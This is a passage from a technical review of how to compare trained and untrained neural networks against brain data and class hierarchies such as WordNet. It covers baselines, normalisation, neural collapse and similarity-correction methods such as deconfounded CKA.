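where $\eta$ is the step size, $\mu_k$ is the class mean and $\bar\mu$ is the average feature vector of all images. The cosines between the readout weights now equal the cosines between the centred class means of the untrained network. The features themselves have not changed, because a readout of zeros passes no error signal back to them. If the random features already placed dogs near horses, the readout weights would therefore show it after a single step. A hierarchy that appears early in the readout weights is weak evidence that the network has learned new features.

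With more fitting steps, the readout depends more on the differences that separate easily confused classes, and its cosines can drift away from those of the class means. The analyst should therefore also fit a new readout on the trained network's frozen features, using the same procedure and number of steps, and compare the two fitted readouts.

An untrained network's confusion matrix has the same fault, and fitting a readout on the random features fixes it too. The matrix is also usually not uniform, contrary to what Alsallakh and colleagues wrote. After several random ReLU layers, the feature vectors of all images point in similar directions, so the same few classes tend to get the highest score for nearly every image. The matrix then has a few full columns and many empty ones. Only the average over many random readouts is uniform.

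### Image size, weight scale and batch normalisation

Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, provides numbers for several of the other choices. Leutenegger trained a small CNN with three convolutional layers on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, and used RSA to compare both the trained network and untrained copies with V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The brain data were functional MRI (fMRI) recordings from three people who viewed 720 photographs of different objects from the THINGS dataset. The untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022, but according to a revision note added since, this order is not robust.

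**Image size.** The CNN was trained on 32 by 32 pixel images, but the comparison used 224 by 224. In a closely matched set of networks, the untrained network led the trained one by 0.030 at 224 pixels, but both scored about 0.045 at 32. The untrained network still led by 0.035 when the photographs were shrunk to 32 pixels and then enlarged to 224, which adds no detail. The trained filters were apparently at a disadvantage because the patterns they had learned appeared seven times larger. A baseline comparison should therefore include the image size used in training.

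**Weight scale.** In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation, doubling every weight lengthens the feature vectors but leaves the cosines between them unchanged. Most networks have one or the other, so scale matters. For example, if the weights are tiny compared with the biases, the biases determine most of each output and all images get nearly the same features. Leutenegger also tested three alternatives to standard training, two of which started from weights about 2.4 times as large as the untrained network's. Comparing these two with the untrained network therefore mixed the effects of training and scale.

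Written descriptions of the weight scale can also mislead. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* gives the standard deviation of its random weights as the square root of the number of units in the previous layer. The stated purpose is to balance signal strength across layers, which requires one divided by that square root. Weights drawn as described would multiply the signal by about 1,000 in a layer with 1,000 inputs. This is probably a slip in the text, but anyone who rebuilt the baseline from it would get a different network.

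**Batch normalisation.** Many networks contain a step that rescales each channel (the responses of one filter) to a standard range:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-m}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are the channel's stored mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A fresh network stores $m=0$ and $v=1$, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, so the step does almost nothing. In a trained network, the step subtracts each channel's average over the training images. The two networks therefore differ in centring as well as in their weights. To remove this difference, the analyst passes images through the untrained network to record its own means and variances, without changing its weights. Networks with shuffled or noisy weights need this too, since their stored values were computed with the original weights.

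In a follow-up study, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) tested untrained networks with and without this calibration. For one person's most reliable V1 voxels, the two versions' RSA scores differed by 0.047. The uncalibrated version beat the trained network by only 0.028 on the same voxels, so calibration, which most papers do not mention, had a larger effect than training.

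### Seeds and the choice of layer

A seed is the number that fixes a random draw, so different seeds give different untrained networks. Leutenegger used five seeds for each condition. At V1, scores across seeds had a standard deviation of at most 0.006, well below the gap of 0.031. This fits the theory that wide random networks of the same design give nearly the same similarities.

Agreement between seeds can also create false confidence. In the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, all five trained networks scored higher (at least 0.0087) than all five untrained ones (at most 0.0073). Yet when Leutenegger resampled the 720 photographs, the 95% interval for the untrained network's score minus the trained network's ran from −0.014 to 0.004, which includes zero. The photographs were a much larger source of uncertainty than the random weights. *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks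 in rats* initialised ten random AlexNets with the same scheme as the trained version and calculated its confidence intervals across those ten. Such intervals measure variation due to the random weights, but a class hierarchy also needs an interval over images and, where possible, over classes.

The choice of layer can matter more than either. In Leutenegger's earlier study, the untrained network's V1 score was 0.053 in the first convolutional layer and 0.102 in the first fully connected layer. The trained network's best score was 0.022, in the first convolutional layer. The gap between the networks was 0.031 with that layer fixed in advance, but would have been 0.080 using each network's best layer. Leutenegger prefers a fixed layer because the layers differ in their number of features, which can affect the score.

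In work on class hierarchies, a careless choice of layer is more likely to favour the trained network than the untrained one. An analyst may choose the penultimate layer because the trained network's tree looks clearest there, then score the untrained network at the same depth, where its similarities have lost most of their contrast. A fair comparison therefore requires searching for the best layer in each network. Choosing both layers on one set of images and scoring them on another keeps the search from inflating either score.

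Researchers can also select among random weights or architectures. He and colleagues kept the best of several random draws for each layer, so the weights were partly fitted to the task. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to find CNN architectures that match brain data. With random weights, these architectures matched the brain better than trained classifiers did. This shows how much an architecture can contribute, but these networks are not a neutral baseline because the search fitted their design to the brain data.

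### Centring and the apparent advantage at V1

The follow-up study traced the untrained network's lead at V1 to a missing centring step. Suppose an image's feature vector is the sum of a pattern shared by all images, multiplied by a strength $g$, and a part specific to that image. Let the shared pattern and the specific parts have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. The cosine between images $i$ and $j$ is then

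$$\frac{g_i g_j + c_{ij}}{\sqrt{(g_i^2+1)(g_j^2+1)}}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between their specific parts. Two faint photographs of cats with $g=1$ and $c_{ij}=0.5$ get a cosine of 0.75. A high-contrast cat and a high-contrast truck with $g=3$ and $c_{ij}=0$ get 0.90, so the cat seems closer to the truck than the faint cats are to each other. If the average strength over all images is 2 and the specific parts cancel out on average, subtracting the average vector leaves strengths of −1 for the faint images and 1 for the high-contrast ones. The cosines become 0.75 for the two cats and 0.50 for the cat and the truck, which is the expected order.

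Brain recordings also contain a shared pattern, since some voxels respond strongly to almost everything. Leutenegger's original analysis standardised each voxel over all 9,840 trials. But all 720 photographs came from a single session for each person, and the average response in that session differed from the average over the whole experiment, so this difference remained in all 720 patterns. Removing it reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005.

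Leutenegger then used the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), with 515 scenes that all eight participants had seen. He predicted in advance that the untrained network would again score higher than the trained one if the shared pattern stayed in the data. The table gives the untrained network's RSA score minus the trained network's. For "standardised features", each network feature also had its mean subtracted and was divided by its standard deviation over the images.

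| Voxel normalisation | THINGS | NSD | THINGS, standardised features | NSD, standardised features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 | +0.002 | −0.004 |
| Over the whole experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 | −0.011 | −0.015 |
| Within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 | −0.014 | −0.016 |

The prediction held for all eight people. There was a clear lead only when the voxels had a shared pattern and the network features were not centred. Normalising over the whole experiment did no harm in NSD because the scenes had appeared across 30 sessions, so no single session's average remained in the data.

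The untrained network's apparent advantage came from response strength, not from capturing V1's responses better. When the shared pattern remains, the distances between brain patterns mostly reflect how strongly V1 responds to each image. The untrained network's distances also depended heavily on response strength. In NSD, they correlated at 0.56 with a table built from strength alone, compared with 0.21 for the trained network. Yet both networks were about equally good at matching which images evoked strong responses in the brain (0.189 and 0.187). After Leutenegger removed the effect of strength from both the brain's and the networks' distances, the difference between the networks went from +0.116 to −0.009.

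The trained network did better throughout in a different kind of comparison. Leutenegger used ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights, to predict each voxel's response from the features of the first convolutional layer. In THINGS, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.021 to 0.045 lower for the untrained network, depending on how much spatial detail the features kept. The untrained network did worse with all five seeds, and in NSD it did worse for all eight people. The normalisation problem does not affect this analysis, because a shared pattern adds a constant to each voxel, which the regression's intercept absorbs.

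To test how much the results depended on the analysis, Leutenegger combined four ways of normalising features, three distance measures and three ways of normalising voxels. Some of the 36 combinations are mathematically equivalent, which leaves 28 distinct analyses. In THINGS, the untrained network was clearly ahead in five analyses and clearly behind in nine, and the other 14 were inconclusive. In NSD with its standard normalisation, it was never clearly ahead and was clearly behind in 13.

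The explanation is well supported for NSD and less complete for THINGS. With Euclidean distance, which a shared pattern cannot affect, the untrained network still led by 0.023 in THINGS for all three people, and Leutenegger has no explanation for this. Of 88 predictions written beforehand, 24 failed, and he wrote many of the later predictions after seeing earlier results. The main network was also small. In NSD, however, six larger architectures trained on ImageNet all scored higher than their untrained versions in the analysis where random weights had originally done better.

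Both networks were poor models of V1. Two simple measurements, brightness and local contrast, predicted V1 voxels better than any version of the small network in both datasets. In the earlier RSA comparison, a single brightness value per image scored 0.054, the same as the untrained network. A simple-feature baseline would have shown that the untrained network's score could be reached without its architecture.

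For class hierarchies, centring matters mainly for the network's features, because WordNet has no response strengths. Random ReLU layers give all images a large shared component, which can hide differences between classes and make the baseline look weaker than it is. Leaving this component in could therefore enlarge the gap between the trained and untrained networks, the opposite of what happened at V1. Subtracting each network's average feature vector from its features removes this risk, and scoring both networks with and without the subtraction shows whether the gap depends on it.

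### Other reports of brain-like untrained networks

Leutenegger presents the result as bearing on two earlier reports of successful untrained networks at V1. Neither of them depends on the same comparison.

Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, studied IT, not V1. The version that Leutenegger cites, *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled*, also covers IT. Truzzi and Cusack compared network distances with fMRI from 15 adults who had viewed 92 images. The networks were the standard AlexNet and a variant that uses batch normalisation and begins with fixed edge detectors, which remove colour.

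The variant with random weights matched IT better overall than the trained standard AlexNet. That comparison changes both the architecture and the weights, so comparing each design before and after training is more informative. Training improved the standard AlexNet's match in every layer except the first. In the variant, training with or without labels worsened the match in four of the five convolutional layers.

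Truzzi and Cusack conclude that architecture can contribute more than learned weights in some CNNs. They acknowledge that the variant's edge detectors might be responsible, but note that in earlier work hand-made edge features matched IT much less well than AlexNet did. They do not report how many random networks they drew or how they set the batch-normalisation values, and both could affect the result. Leutenegger did not reanalyse their data, so the shared-pattern explanation remains untested for IT. In a neighbouring object-selective region, his trained network scored higher than the untrained one in all 36 combinations for THINGS, and clearly higher in 20.

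Other evidence suggests that trained networks match IT better. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) found that trained models accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in human IT than untrained ones. A follow-up by Truzzi and Cusack (2020), *Understanding CNNs*, may explain part of the conflict. It supports the hypothesis that untrained networks capture perceptual aspects of IT while trained networks capture semantic ones. If so, an untrained network can match IT well without separating animals from artefacts, so a good match to IT cannot replace a direct test of the class hierarchy.

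In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) greatly increased the number of random features in untrained networks of three designs and fitted linear maps from these features to monkey and human brain responses. Adding features helped the convolutional design most, which supports a special role for convolution. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, the untrained CNNs matched the monkey data much more closely than they matched responses in human high-level visual areas, where meaning probably plays a larger part.

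The normalisation problem at V1 does not undermine this finding, because a linear map with an intercept absorbs any constant pattern. Leutenegger's regression result doesn't contradict it either, since his first convolutional layer had only 32 channels, and a very wide random layer gives the linear map many more features to select and combine. A class similarity matrix built from class means involves no such selection, so the groups that a linear map could extract from a wide random network may not appear in the network's tree.

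## What trained networks show that untrained ones do not

Mahner and colleagues studied which properties of images different models pick out in common. They ran the same analysis on 162 vision models, on untrained networks, on raw pixels and on random noise. Their study gives some of the most direct evidence on what training adds, although whether one model's classes form a tree is a separate question.

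The 162 models include 99 CNNs and 51 vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. Some models learned from labels, some from images alone and some from images with captions. The researchers gave every model 22,248 photographs from THINGS, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and took the feature vectors from the penultimate layer.

### Splitting a similarity table into dimensions

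For each model, the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ was

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$ and $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The researchers set $\sigma$ to a fraction of each model's median distance, usually 0.4 to 0.5. At 0.45, two images at half the median distance have a similarity of 0.54, two at the median distance 0.08, and two at one and a half times the median 0.004. The table therefore mostly records which images are close together. It has little to say about long distances, on which the top branches of a class tree depend.

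Because the formula uses Euclidean distance, it avoids the centring problem of the V1 comparisons.

Mahner and colleagues then approximated each table $S$ by

$$S \approx W W^{\top}$$

where $W$ has one row per image, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, and its entries (loadings) give the strength of that dimension in each image. Suppose one dimension stands for animals and another for greenness. A frog with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 has a similarity of 0.56 to a dog with loadings of 0.8 and 0, and of 0.54 to a fern with loadings of 0 and 0.9. The dog and the fern have a similarity of 0.

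The researchers compared two models by pairing the models' dimensions one to one and taking the squared cosine between the paired columns. They corrected these scores for chance with 1,000 shuffles of the images, much as Gröger and colleagues do, setting scores below the shuffled threshold to zero. A dimension's universality is its average corrected score over all the other models.

One-to-one pairing can give two models a low score even when they contain the same category information, because they may divide it differently. For example, one model might have a dimension with equal loadings on 100 animal photographs, while another has separate dimensions for the 50 taken indoors and the 50 taken outdoors. The first model's dimension has a squared cosine of 0.5 with each of these, but it can pair with only one, so the other must pair with something else.

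### Scores before and after training

Mahner and colleagues used randomly initialised versions of all 79 distinct architectures in their collection as the untrained baseline. The pixel baseline used the first 50 principal components of the raw images.

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Mean universality | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models | The 162 models | 0.196 | 0.112 |
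| Untrained networks | The 162 models | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| Pixels | The 162 models | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Random noise | The 162 models | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| Untrained networks | Each other | 0.223 | 0.117 |

Noise gets a score above zero because about 5% of comparisons pass the threshold by chance, and setting the others to zero leaves no negative values to offset them. The untrained networks score only 0.017 above noise, compared with 0.166 for the trained models. So very few of the dimensions that trained models share in the penultimate layer are present before training.

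The 162 "trained" models include one ResNet with random weights. Even if the untrained networks agreed with it as well as they agree with each other, it would raise their average agreement with the group by only about 0.001.

The choice of layer is a larger concern, because random ReLU layers reduce the contrast between similar and dissimilar images, and scaling $\sigma$ to the median distance does not fully restore it. For the two pairs of images with starting cosines of 0.9 and 0.5, the squared distance for the less similar pair is 5 times that for the other pair in pixel space, but only 2.3 times after ten random layers. An earlier layer of the untrained networks might therefore have scored higher.

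Mahner and colleagues also measured universality in earlier layers of the 162 models. The mean was 0.377 a tenth of the way through the network, 0.349 halfway and 0.243 nine tenths of the way through. Agreement was highest near the input, where even random filters capture edges and texture. The paper reports the untrained baseline only for the penultimate layer, so we don't know how much of the 0.377 required training.

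### Agreement without learning

The untrained networks agreed with each other slightly more (0.223) than the trained models did (0.196), so agreement between models is not by itself evidence that training led them to a common set of dimensions. The evidence for learning is that the trained models share dimensions that the untrained ones mostly lack.

Mahner and colleagues suggest that the untrained networks agree because they all process images with the same statistics. This explanation fits the theory of random layers. The collection also includes closely related designs, such as ResNets of several depths, which may raise the agreement. The researchers compared pixels only with the 162 models, not with the untrained networks, so the agreement of 0.223 could reflect similarity in the pixels, the effects of convolution and pooling, or both.

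### Human choices and monkey recordings

Universality measures resemblance to other models. Mahner and colleagues compared the networks with people using 4.58 million odd-one-out choices among photographs of the 1,854 kinds of object, one photograph per kind. They also used each network's 50 dimensions to predict the activity at 298 recording sites in the IT cortex of two macaques.

| Measure | Trained | Untrained | Chance |
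|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy | 0.438 | 0.352 | 0.333 |
| Correlation with IT activity | 0.355 | 0.162 | 0 |

The odd-one-out result is the study's closest thing to a test of human-looking classes with an untrained control. Random weights beat guessing by 0.019, and trained weights beat it by 0.105. On this measure, most of the agreement with people appeared only with training, though expressing these gaps as shares of that agreement requires further assumptions.

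Ordinary training also failed to capture much of how people judge similarity. Mahner and colleagues tested nine models that were trained further to match human similarity judgments. Accuracy rose from 0.480 to 0.579. This gain of 0.099 is larger than the 0.086 difference between untrained and trained networks, though the two comparisons use different sets of models, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

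The monkey result doesn't necessarily conflict with Kazemian and colleagues' finding that very wide untrained CNNs matched monkey recordings well. Kazemian and colleagues' linear map could draw on a huge number of random features, while Mahner and colleagues' had only 50 dimensions.

Architecture still had some effect on the match with people. Among untrained networks, those with more universal dimensions (measured against other untrained networks) predicted human choices better, with a correlation of 0.67. The ConvMixer architecture, an outlier with universality near zero, may have influenced this figure. The correlation between universality and IT prediction was only 0.06. Mahner and colleagues conclude that architecture and image statistics may contribute to dimensions that predict human choices. Some of those choices may depend on colour or shape, which random features also capture.

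### What the shared dimensions contain

Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and asked whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual property, both or neither. The majority answer was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal ones. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, the majority answer included a concept, with or without a visual property.

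The researchers then checked these labels by using four feature models to predict the loadings on categories left out of the fit. One semantic model described each category by the vector that the language model BERT gives its name, and the other by its similarities to the other categories in WordNet. One visual model used 18 image statistics, covering properties such as brightness, colour, edges and spatial frequency, and the other used the first-layer features of an untrained ResNet-50.

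If a feature model captures the concepts behind the labels, it should predict dimensions labelled conceptual better than it predicts the rest. The AUC measures this as the probability that the model predicts a randomly chosen dimension with the label better than a randomly chosen one without it, so chance is 0.5. For dimensions that viewers labelled conceptual, or both conceptual and visual, the AUC was 0.79 for BERT and 0.82 for WordNet, while the visual models were at chance. For dimensions labelled visual or both, it was 0.73 for the image statistics and 0.75 for the untrained features, while the semantic models were at chance.

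Trained networks therefore contain visual dimensions that random filters can predict and conceptual ones that the filters cannot. The conceptual dimensions are also more widely shared. Across all 8,100 dimensions, a dimension's universality had a rank correlation of 0.68 with how well WordNet predicted it and 0.62 with how well BERT did. The correlations for the two visual models were 0.00 and 0.01.

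This comparison somewhat favours the semantic models. They have only one description per category, so they predicted the average loading of its 12 photographs, while the visual models predicted each photograph's loading separately. Averaging removes much of the variation within a category, which can make prediction easier. A fairer test would average the visual features too. It would also use deeper layers of the untrained ResNet, because the first layer lacks most of the pooling that makes random CNN features sensitive to texture.

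The WordNet result also has no untrained control. The 8,100 dimensions come from the 162 models, and the researchers do not report how well WordNet predicts the dimensions of the 79 untrained networks. Those dimensions could differ from the trained networks' dimensions and still follow WordNet to some extent.

### Shared dimensions are not a tree

Mahner and colleagues measured shared dimensions, not a class hierarchy. One dimension may have high loadings on animals and another on dogs, but universality does not measure whether the models represent dogs as a subgroup of animals. Fifty categories that form no larger groups could all have high universality if every model contained them.

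A tree also depends on parts of the similarity table that models do not share. The researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured how much less of the table the others explained. This loss had almost no correlation with universality (0.01), so dimensions specific to one model contributed about as much as common ones. The gap between 0.196 and 0.047 therefore can't be used to calculate how much a hierarchy differs between trained and untrained networks.

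The THINGS photographs would allow a direct test. An analyst could run each architecture with trained and then random weights, average the feature vectors of the 12 photographs in each category, build a class similarity matrix and score it against WordNet. This method would keep the long distances that the similarity formula suppresses. With 1,854 categories, the analyst could also score the division between animals and artefacts separately from finer groupings.

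### Training that adds little

Some trained networks score barely higher than untrained ones. The collection includes 25 ResNet-50 networks from the Taskonomy project, trained on the same images for different tasks. Average universality for groups of related tasks ranged from 0.05 to 0.12. Tasks that require recognising objects or scenes produced the most universal dimensions, and tasks about two-dimensional image structure produced the least. A network trained to remove noise from images had the lowest individual score.

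Mahner and colleagues also compared four versions of AlexNet, each trained without labels on a different set of images. Universality was 0.056 for the version trained on faces, 0.086 for scenes, 0.102 for a varied collection of photographs and 0.106 for ImageNet, compared with an untrained average of 0.047. The face dataset was more than twice the size of ImageNet, so a shortage of images does not explain its low score. Its narrow content is a more likely explanation, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

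The size of the gap between trained and untrained networks depends on what the trained network learned. Training a network only on faces changes all its weights but does little to teach it to separate animals from artefacts. Comparing that network with an untrained one would show little about what an image classifier learns from 1,000 kinds of object.

### Text as the reference

In earlier work, *Words as a window*, Dharmaretnam, Foster and Fyshe (2021) directly compared the layers of three CNNs with six sets of word vectors. Five sets came from text and place words used in similar contexts close together. The sixth came from hand-made resources such as WordNet.

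They built one table of similarities between concepts from a CNN layer and another from the word vectors, and compared the two with a "2 vs. 2" test. For dog and truck, the test correlates dog's similarities to all the other concepts in the CNN table with dog's similarities in the word-vector table, and does the same for truck. It then repeats this with the concepts swapped, correlating dog with truck and truck with dog. The pair passes if the matched correlations have a larger sum than the swapped ones. For example, matched correlations of 0.5 and 0.4 would pass against swapped ones of 0.1 and 0.2. Guessing would pass half the pairs.

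Dharmaretnam and colleagues chose text partly to avoid relying on similarities between images, such as the outdoor backgrounds in many animal photographs. But an independent reference still needs a baseline. If pixels group animals by their green backgrounds and text groups them by meaning, the two tables will agree for different reasons.

A network can score well on this test by making a single broad division. Suppose the network and the text both separate animals from artefacts, the network makes no finer distinctions, and each group contains half the concepts. About half of all pairs then have one animal and one artefact, and these always pass. Pairs from the same group pass half the time by chance, so the accuracy is about 75%. The researchers used 1,000 permutation tests to set a confidence interval around 50%, but attributing the agreement to training would also require running the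 same test on an untrained copy of each layer.

### Readout weights and WordNet during training

Following a network through training is another way to separate learned structure from what was already there. Filus and Żarski trained six networks from scratch for 400 epochs on Mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Two were standard CNNs, one was a CNN with features borrowed from transformers, two were transformers, and one combined both designs. The researchers compared the cosines between readout weights with a WordNet similarity equal to the inverse of the shortest path between two classes. They found three phases:

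- **Surge.** The readout weights of related classes quickly became more alike. Similarity between each class and its closest classes peaked at about epoch 15 in the CNNs and epoch 40 in the transformers.
- **Refinement.** The weights of similar classes moved apart again, and agreement with WordNet fell slightly.
- **Stabilisation.** The similarities changed little while the networks continued to reduce their errors.

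Agreement with WordNet rose most in about the first 25 epochs, while accuracy and loss continued to improve substantially for 50 to 100 epochs. After five epochs, ResNet18's similarity matrix already had blocks for animals and artefacts. The blocks were much weaker in the transformer SwinV2, but by epoch 200 the two matrices looked almost the same. Filus and Żarski found similar phases on CIFAR-100.

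They describe their networks as starting with no knowledge in the classifier, which is true of the readout weights but not necessarily of the features. In the first phase, the readout may be learning similarities that the features had from the start, while training also changes the features. A curve for the readout weights alone cannot separate these two processes.

Filus and Żarski's index can also start well above zero. After rescaling from 0 to 1, the 4,950 cosines between 100 random weight vectors would have a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. If the rescaled WordNet similarities had a standard deviation equal to their mean, the index would be about 0.68 before training, even though the cosines and the WordNet similarities would be unrelated. Only a rise above that starting value would indicate agreement with WordNet.

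The faster surge in CNNs has at least two possible explanations. CNNs may learn useful features sooner, or convolution and pooling may give them better-grouped features before training. Tracking the class means from the initial weights onwards would help distinguish between these explanations.

Filus and Żarski trained a transformer with weight updates so large that its accuracy remained very poor, which makes it close to a control for successful learning. Its readout weights still became somewhat more similar to WordNet, though less so than in the normal version. Its confusion matrix showed a hierarchy at epoch 5, but the hierarchy then faded, and the network's errors remained close to random on average. Broad groups can therefore appear in a network that never becomes a good classifier. This network is not an untrained baseline, however, because the large updates may have changed its features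 considerably.

Groups appeared later in the normal networks' confusion matrices than in their readout weights. Early confusion matrices had vertical stripes because the networks assigned images from many classes to the same few labels, as an untrained network tends to do. A clear hierarchy emerged in the confusion matrices only after about 25 epochs, and later in some transformers. At epoch 5, an analyst could therefore find a hierarchy in ResNet18's readout weights but hardly any in its errors.

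### How neural collapse can reverse the gap

In the refinement phase, training moves similar classes apart. If this continues to full neural collapse, all class means become equally far apart and the penultimate layer no longer has a hierarchy to measure. The training gap can then be negative, even if the network relied on broad groups earlier in training.

If the class means have a limited length, the arrangement that keeps even the closest pair as far apart as possible puts every pair at the same angle. The size of this angle follows from centring. Let the $K$ centred class means $m_k$ all have length 1, and let every pair have cosine $c$. Centred means add up to zero, so

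$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k \Big\rVert^2 = K + K(K-1)\,c \quad\text{and therefore}\quad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The cosine is −0.33 for four classes, −0.11 for ten and −0.001 for 1,000. It is the same for dog and cat as for dog and truck.

A small example shows how the gap changes on the way there. Give each of four centred class means a group part of size $g$, which separates animals from vehicles, and a class part of size $s$, which separates the two classes within a group:

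$$\text{dog}=(g,s,0),\quad \text{cat}=(g,-s,0),\quad \text{truck}=(-g,0,s),\quad \text{ship}=(-g,0,-s)$$

The cosine is $(g^2-s^2)/(g^2+s^2)$ within a group and $-g^2/(g^2+s^2)$ for every between-group pair. The table uses invented sizes for $g$ and $s$.

| Stage | $g$ | $s$ | Within groups | Between groups | $\Delta$ | Training gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | – |
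| Early training | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.80 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Later training | 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Full collapse | 2 | 2.83 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.50 |

Early training enlarges the difference between animals and vehicles, and the gap rises to 0.90. The differences within each group then grow relative to the difference between groups. At full collapse the score is lower than before training, although the difference between groups is still twice its original size.

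At that point, a linear classifier could still separate animals from vehicles perfectly using the first coordinate. But it could separate dog and truck from cat and ship just as easily, so the class means no longer match the human grouping better than any other.

As the cosines converge, rank-based scores stay high longer than $\Delta$ does. If all within-group cosines were −0.30 and all between-group cosines −0.35, $\Delta$ would be only 0.05, but every within-group pair would still rank above every between-group pair. Once the true cosines are equal, the order depends only on noise. An untrained network with a weak but consistent grouping would score higher than a network with equal cosines on both kinds of measure.

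Filus and Żarski's networks did not reach this point. Their agreement with WordNet fell only slightly after its peak, and the main blocks were still visible at epoch 200. Collapse also applies to the classes a network was trained to separate, so the network may preserve the relations between photographs of other objects for longer. This may have helped the trained models in Mahner and colleagues' study, since THINGS includes many kinds of object that were not training classes.

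An analyst can detect the effect by scoring both the penultimate layer and an earlier layer at several saved epochs, including the last. If the gap is large early in training and later disappears, the network learned a hierarchy and then flattened it. If the gap stays near zero in every layer from the first epochs onwards, the comparison gives no sign that training strengthened the hierarchy.

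## Subtracting pixel similarity statistically

A training gap compares the trained network's score with a baseline's. An analyst can instead remove the pixel similarities from the network's similarity table by predicting that table from the pixel table, subtracting the prediction and scoring what remains.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a correction for pixel similarity when comparing two networks. Similar images tend to get similar features even when the weights are random, so two networks can have similar tables of image-to-image similarity just because they processed the same images. Cui and colleagues therefore treat pixel similarity as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things look related.

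### The correction step by step

The method starts with two tables for the same images. $K_0$ holds the similarities between the raw images, and $K$ holds the similarities between their feature vectors at one layer. For CKA the entries are dot products, and for RSA they are Euclidean distances. The next step finds the multiple of $K_0$ that comes closest to $K$ and subtracts it:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{0,ij}\,K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} K_{0,ij}^2}, \qquad R = K - \alpha K_0$$

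If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and two images have a similarity of 0.4 in pixels and 0.7 in the network, the residual is $0.7 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. The researchers compute residuals for both networks, each with its own $\alpha$, and then compare the two residual tables $R$.

RSA can correlate the residuals directly, but CKA requires a table that some set of feature vectors could have produced. The subtraction can violate this requirement, for example by giving an image a negative similarity to itself. Cui and colleagues therefore split $R$ into its eigenvectors, drop those with negative eigenvalues and rescale the rest. $R$ has no linear overlap with $K_0$ before this repair, but dropping the negative part always reintroduces some overlap.

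The regression also has no intercept. For CKA this is harmless if the pixels and features are centred, because both tables then average zero. RSA uses distances, which are never negative, so the missing intercept can matter a great deal. Suppose three pairs of images have pixel distances of 2, 4 and 6 and network distances of 5, 6 and 7. Each network distance is exactly half the pixel distance plus 4, so the residuals should be zero. Without an intercept, $\alpha$ is 1.36 and the residuals are 2.29, 0.57 and −1.14, which fall as pixel distance rises. Two networks with this pattern would still agree perfectly after the correction. Random ReLU layers compress distances in much this way, so an analyst applying the method to distances should add an intercept.

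### Random networks that look alike

Cui and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the first layer of ResNet-18, using 20 CIFAR-10 images. They made two random networks by adding different Gaussian noise to every weight of a network trained on ImageNet. They also compared the ImageNet network with a copy they had trained further on CIFAR-10.

| Pair of networks | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
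| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Original and further-trained network | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Before the correction, the random networks looked more alike than the two trained ones, and afterwards they looked less alike. But pixel similarity may not be the only reason for the 0.99. CKA also rises when there are many features and few images, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes, and this test used only 20 images. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) offers an estimator that corrects for the sampling of both images and features. Using it on these networks would help show how much of the drop to 0.43 came from removing pixel similarity.

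The remaining 0.43 is also well above zero for two networks with heavy noise added to their learned weights. Whatever explains this value, the random networks are still not a blank control after the correction.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether they could use the scores to tell trained networks from random ones. They trained 50 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared each with the ImageNet network, expecting these pairs to share simple features in the early layers. They counted a pair as detected if it scored above the 95% interval for pairs of random networks. The table gives the share of pairs detected in each of the network's eight blocks when the 50 random networks were made by adding very large noise.

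| Block | CKA | Corrected CKA | RSA | Corrected RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 to 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction's benefit depends on how the random networks are made. When the researchers shuffled the trained weights instead of adding noise, plain CKA already detected every pair in the first three blocks and 28% in the fourth. The correction raised average detection across all blocks from 41% to 51% for the shuffled networks, compared with 24% to 50% for the noisy ones.

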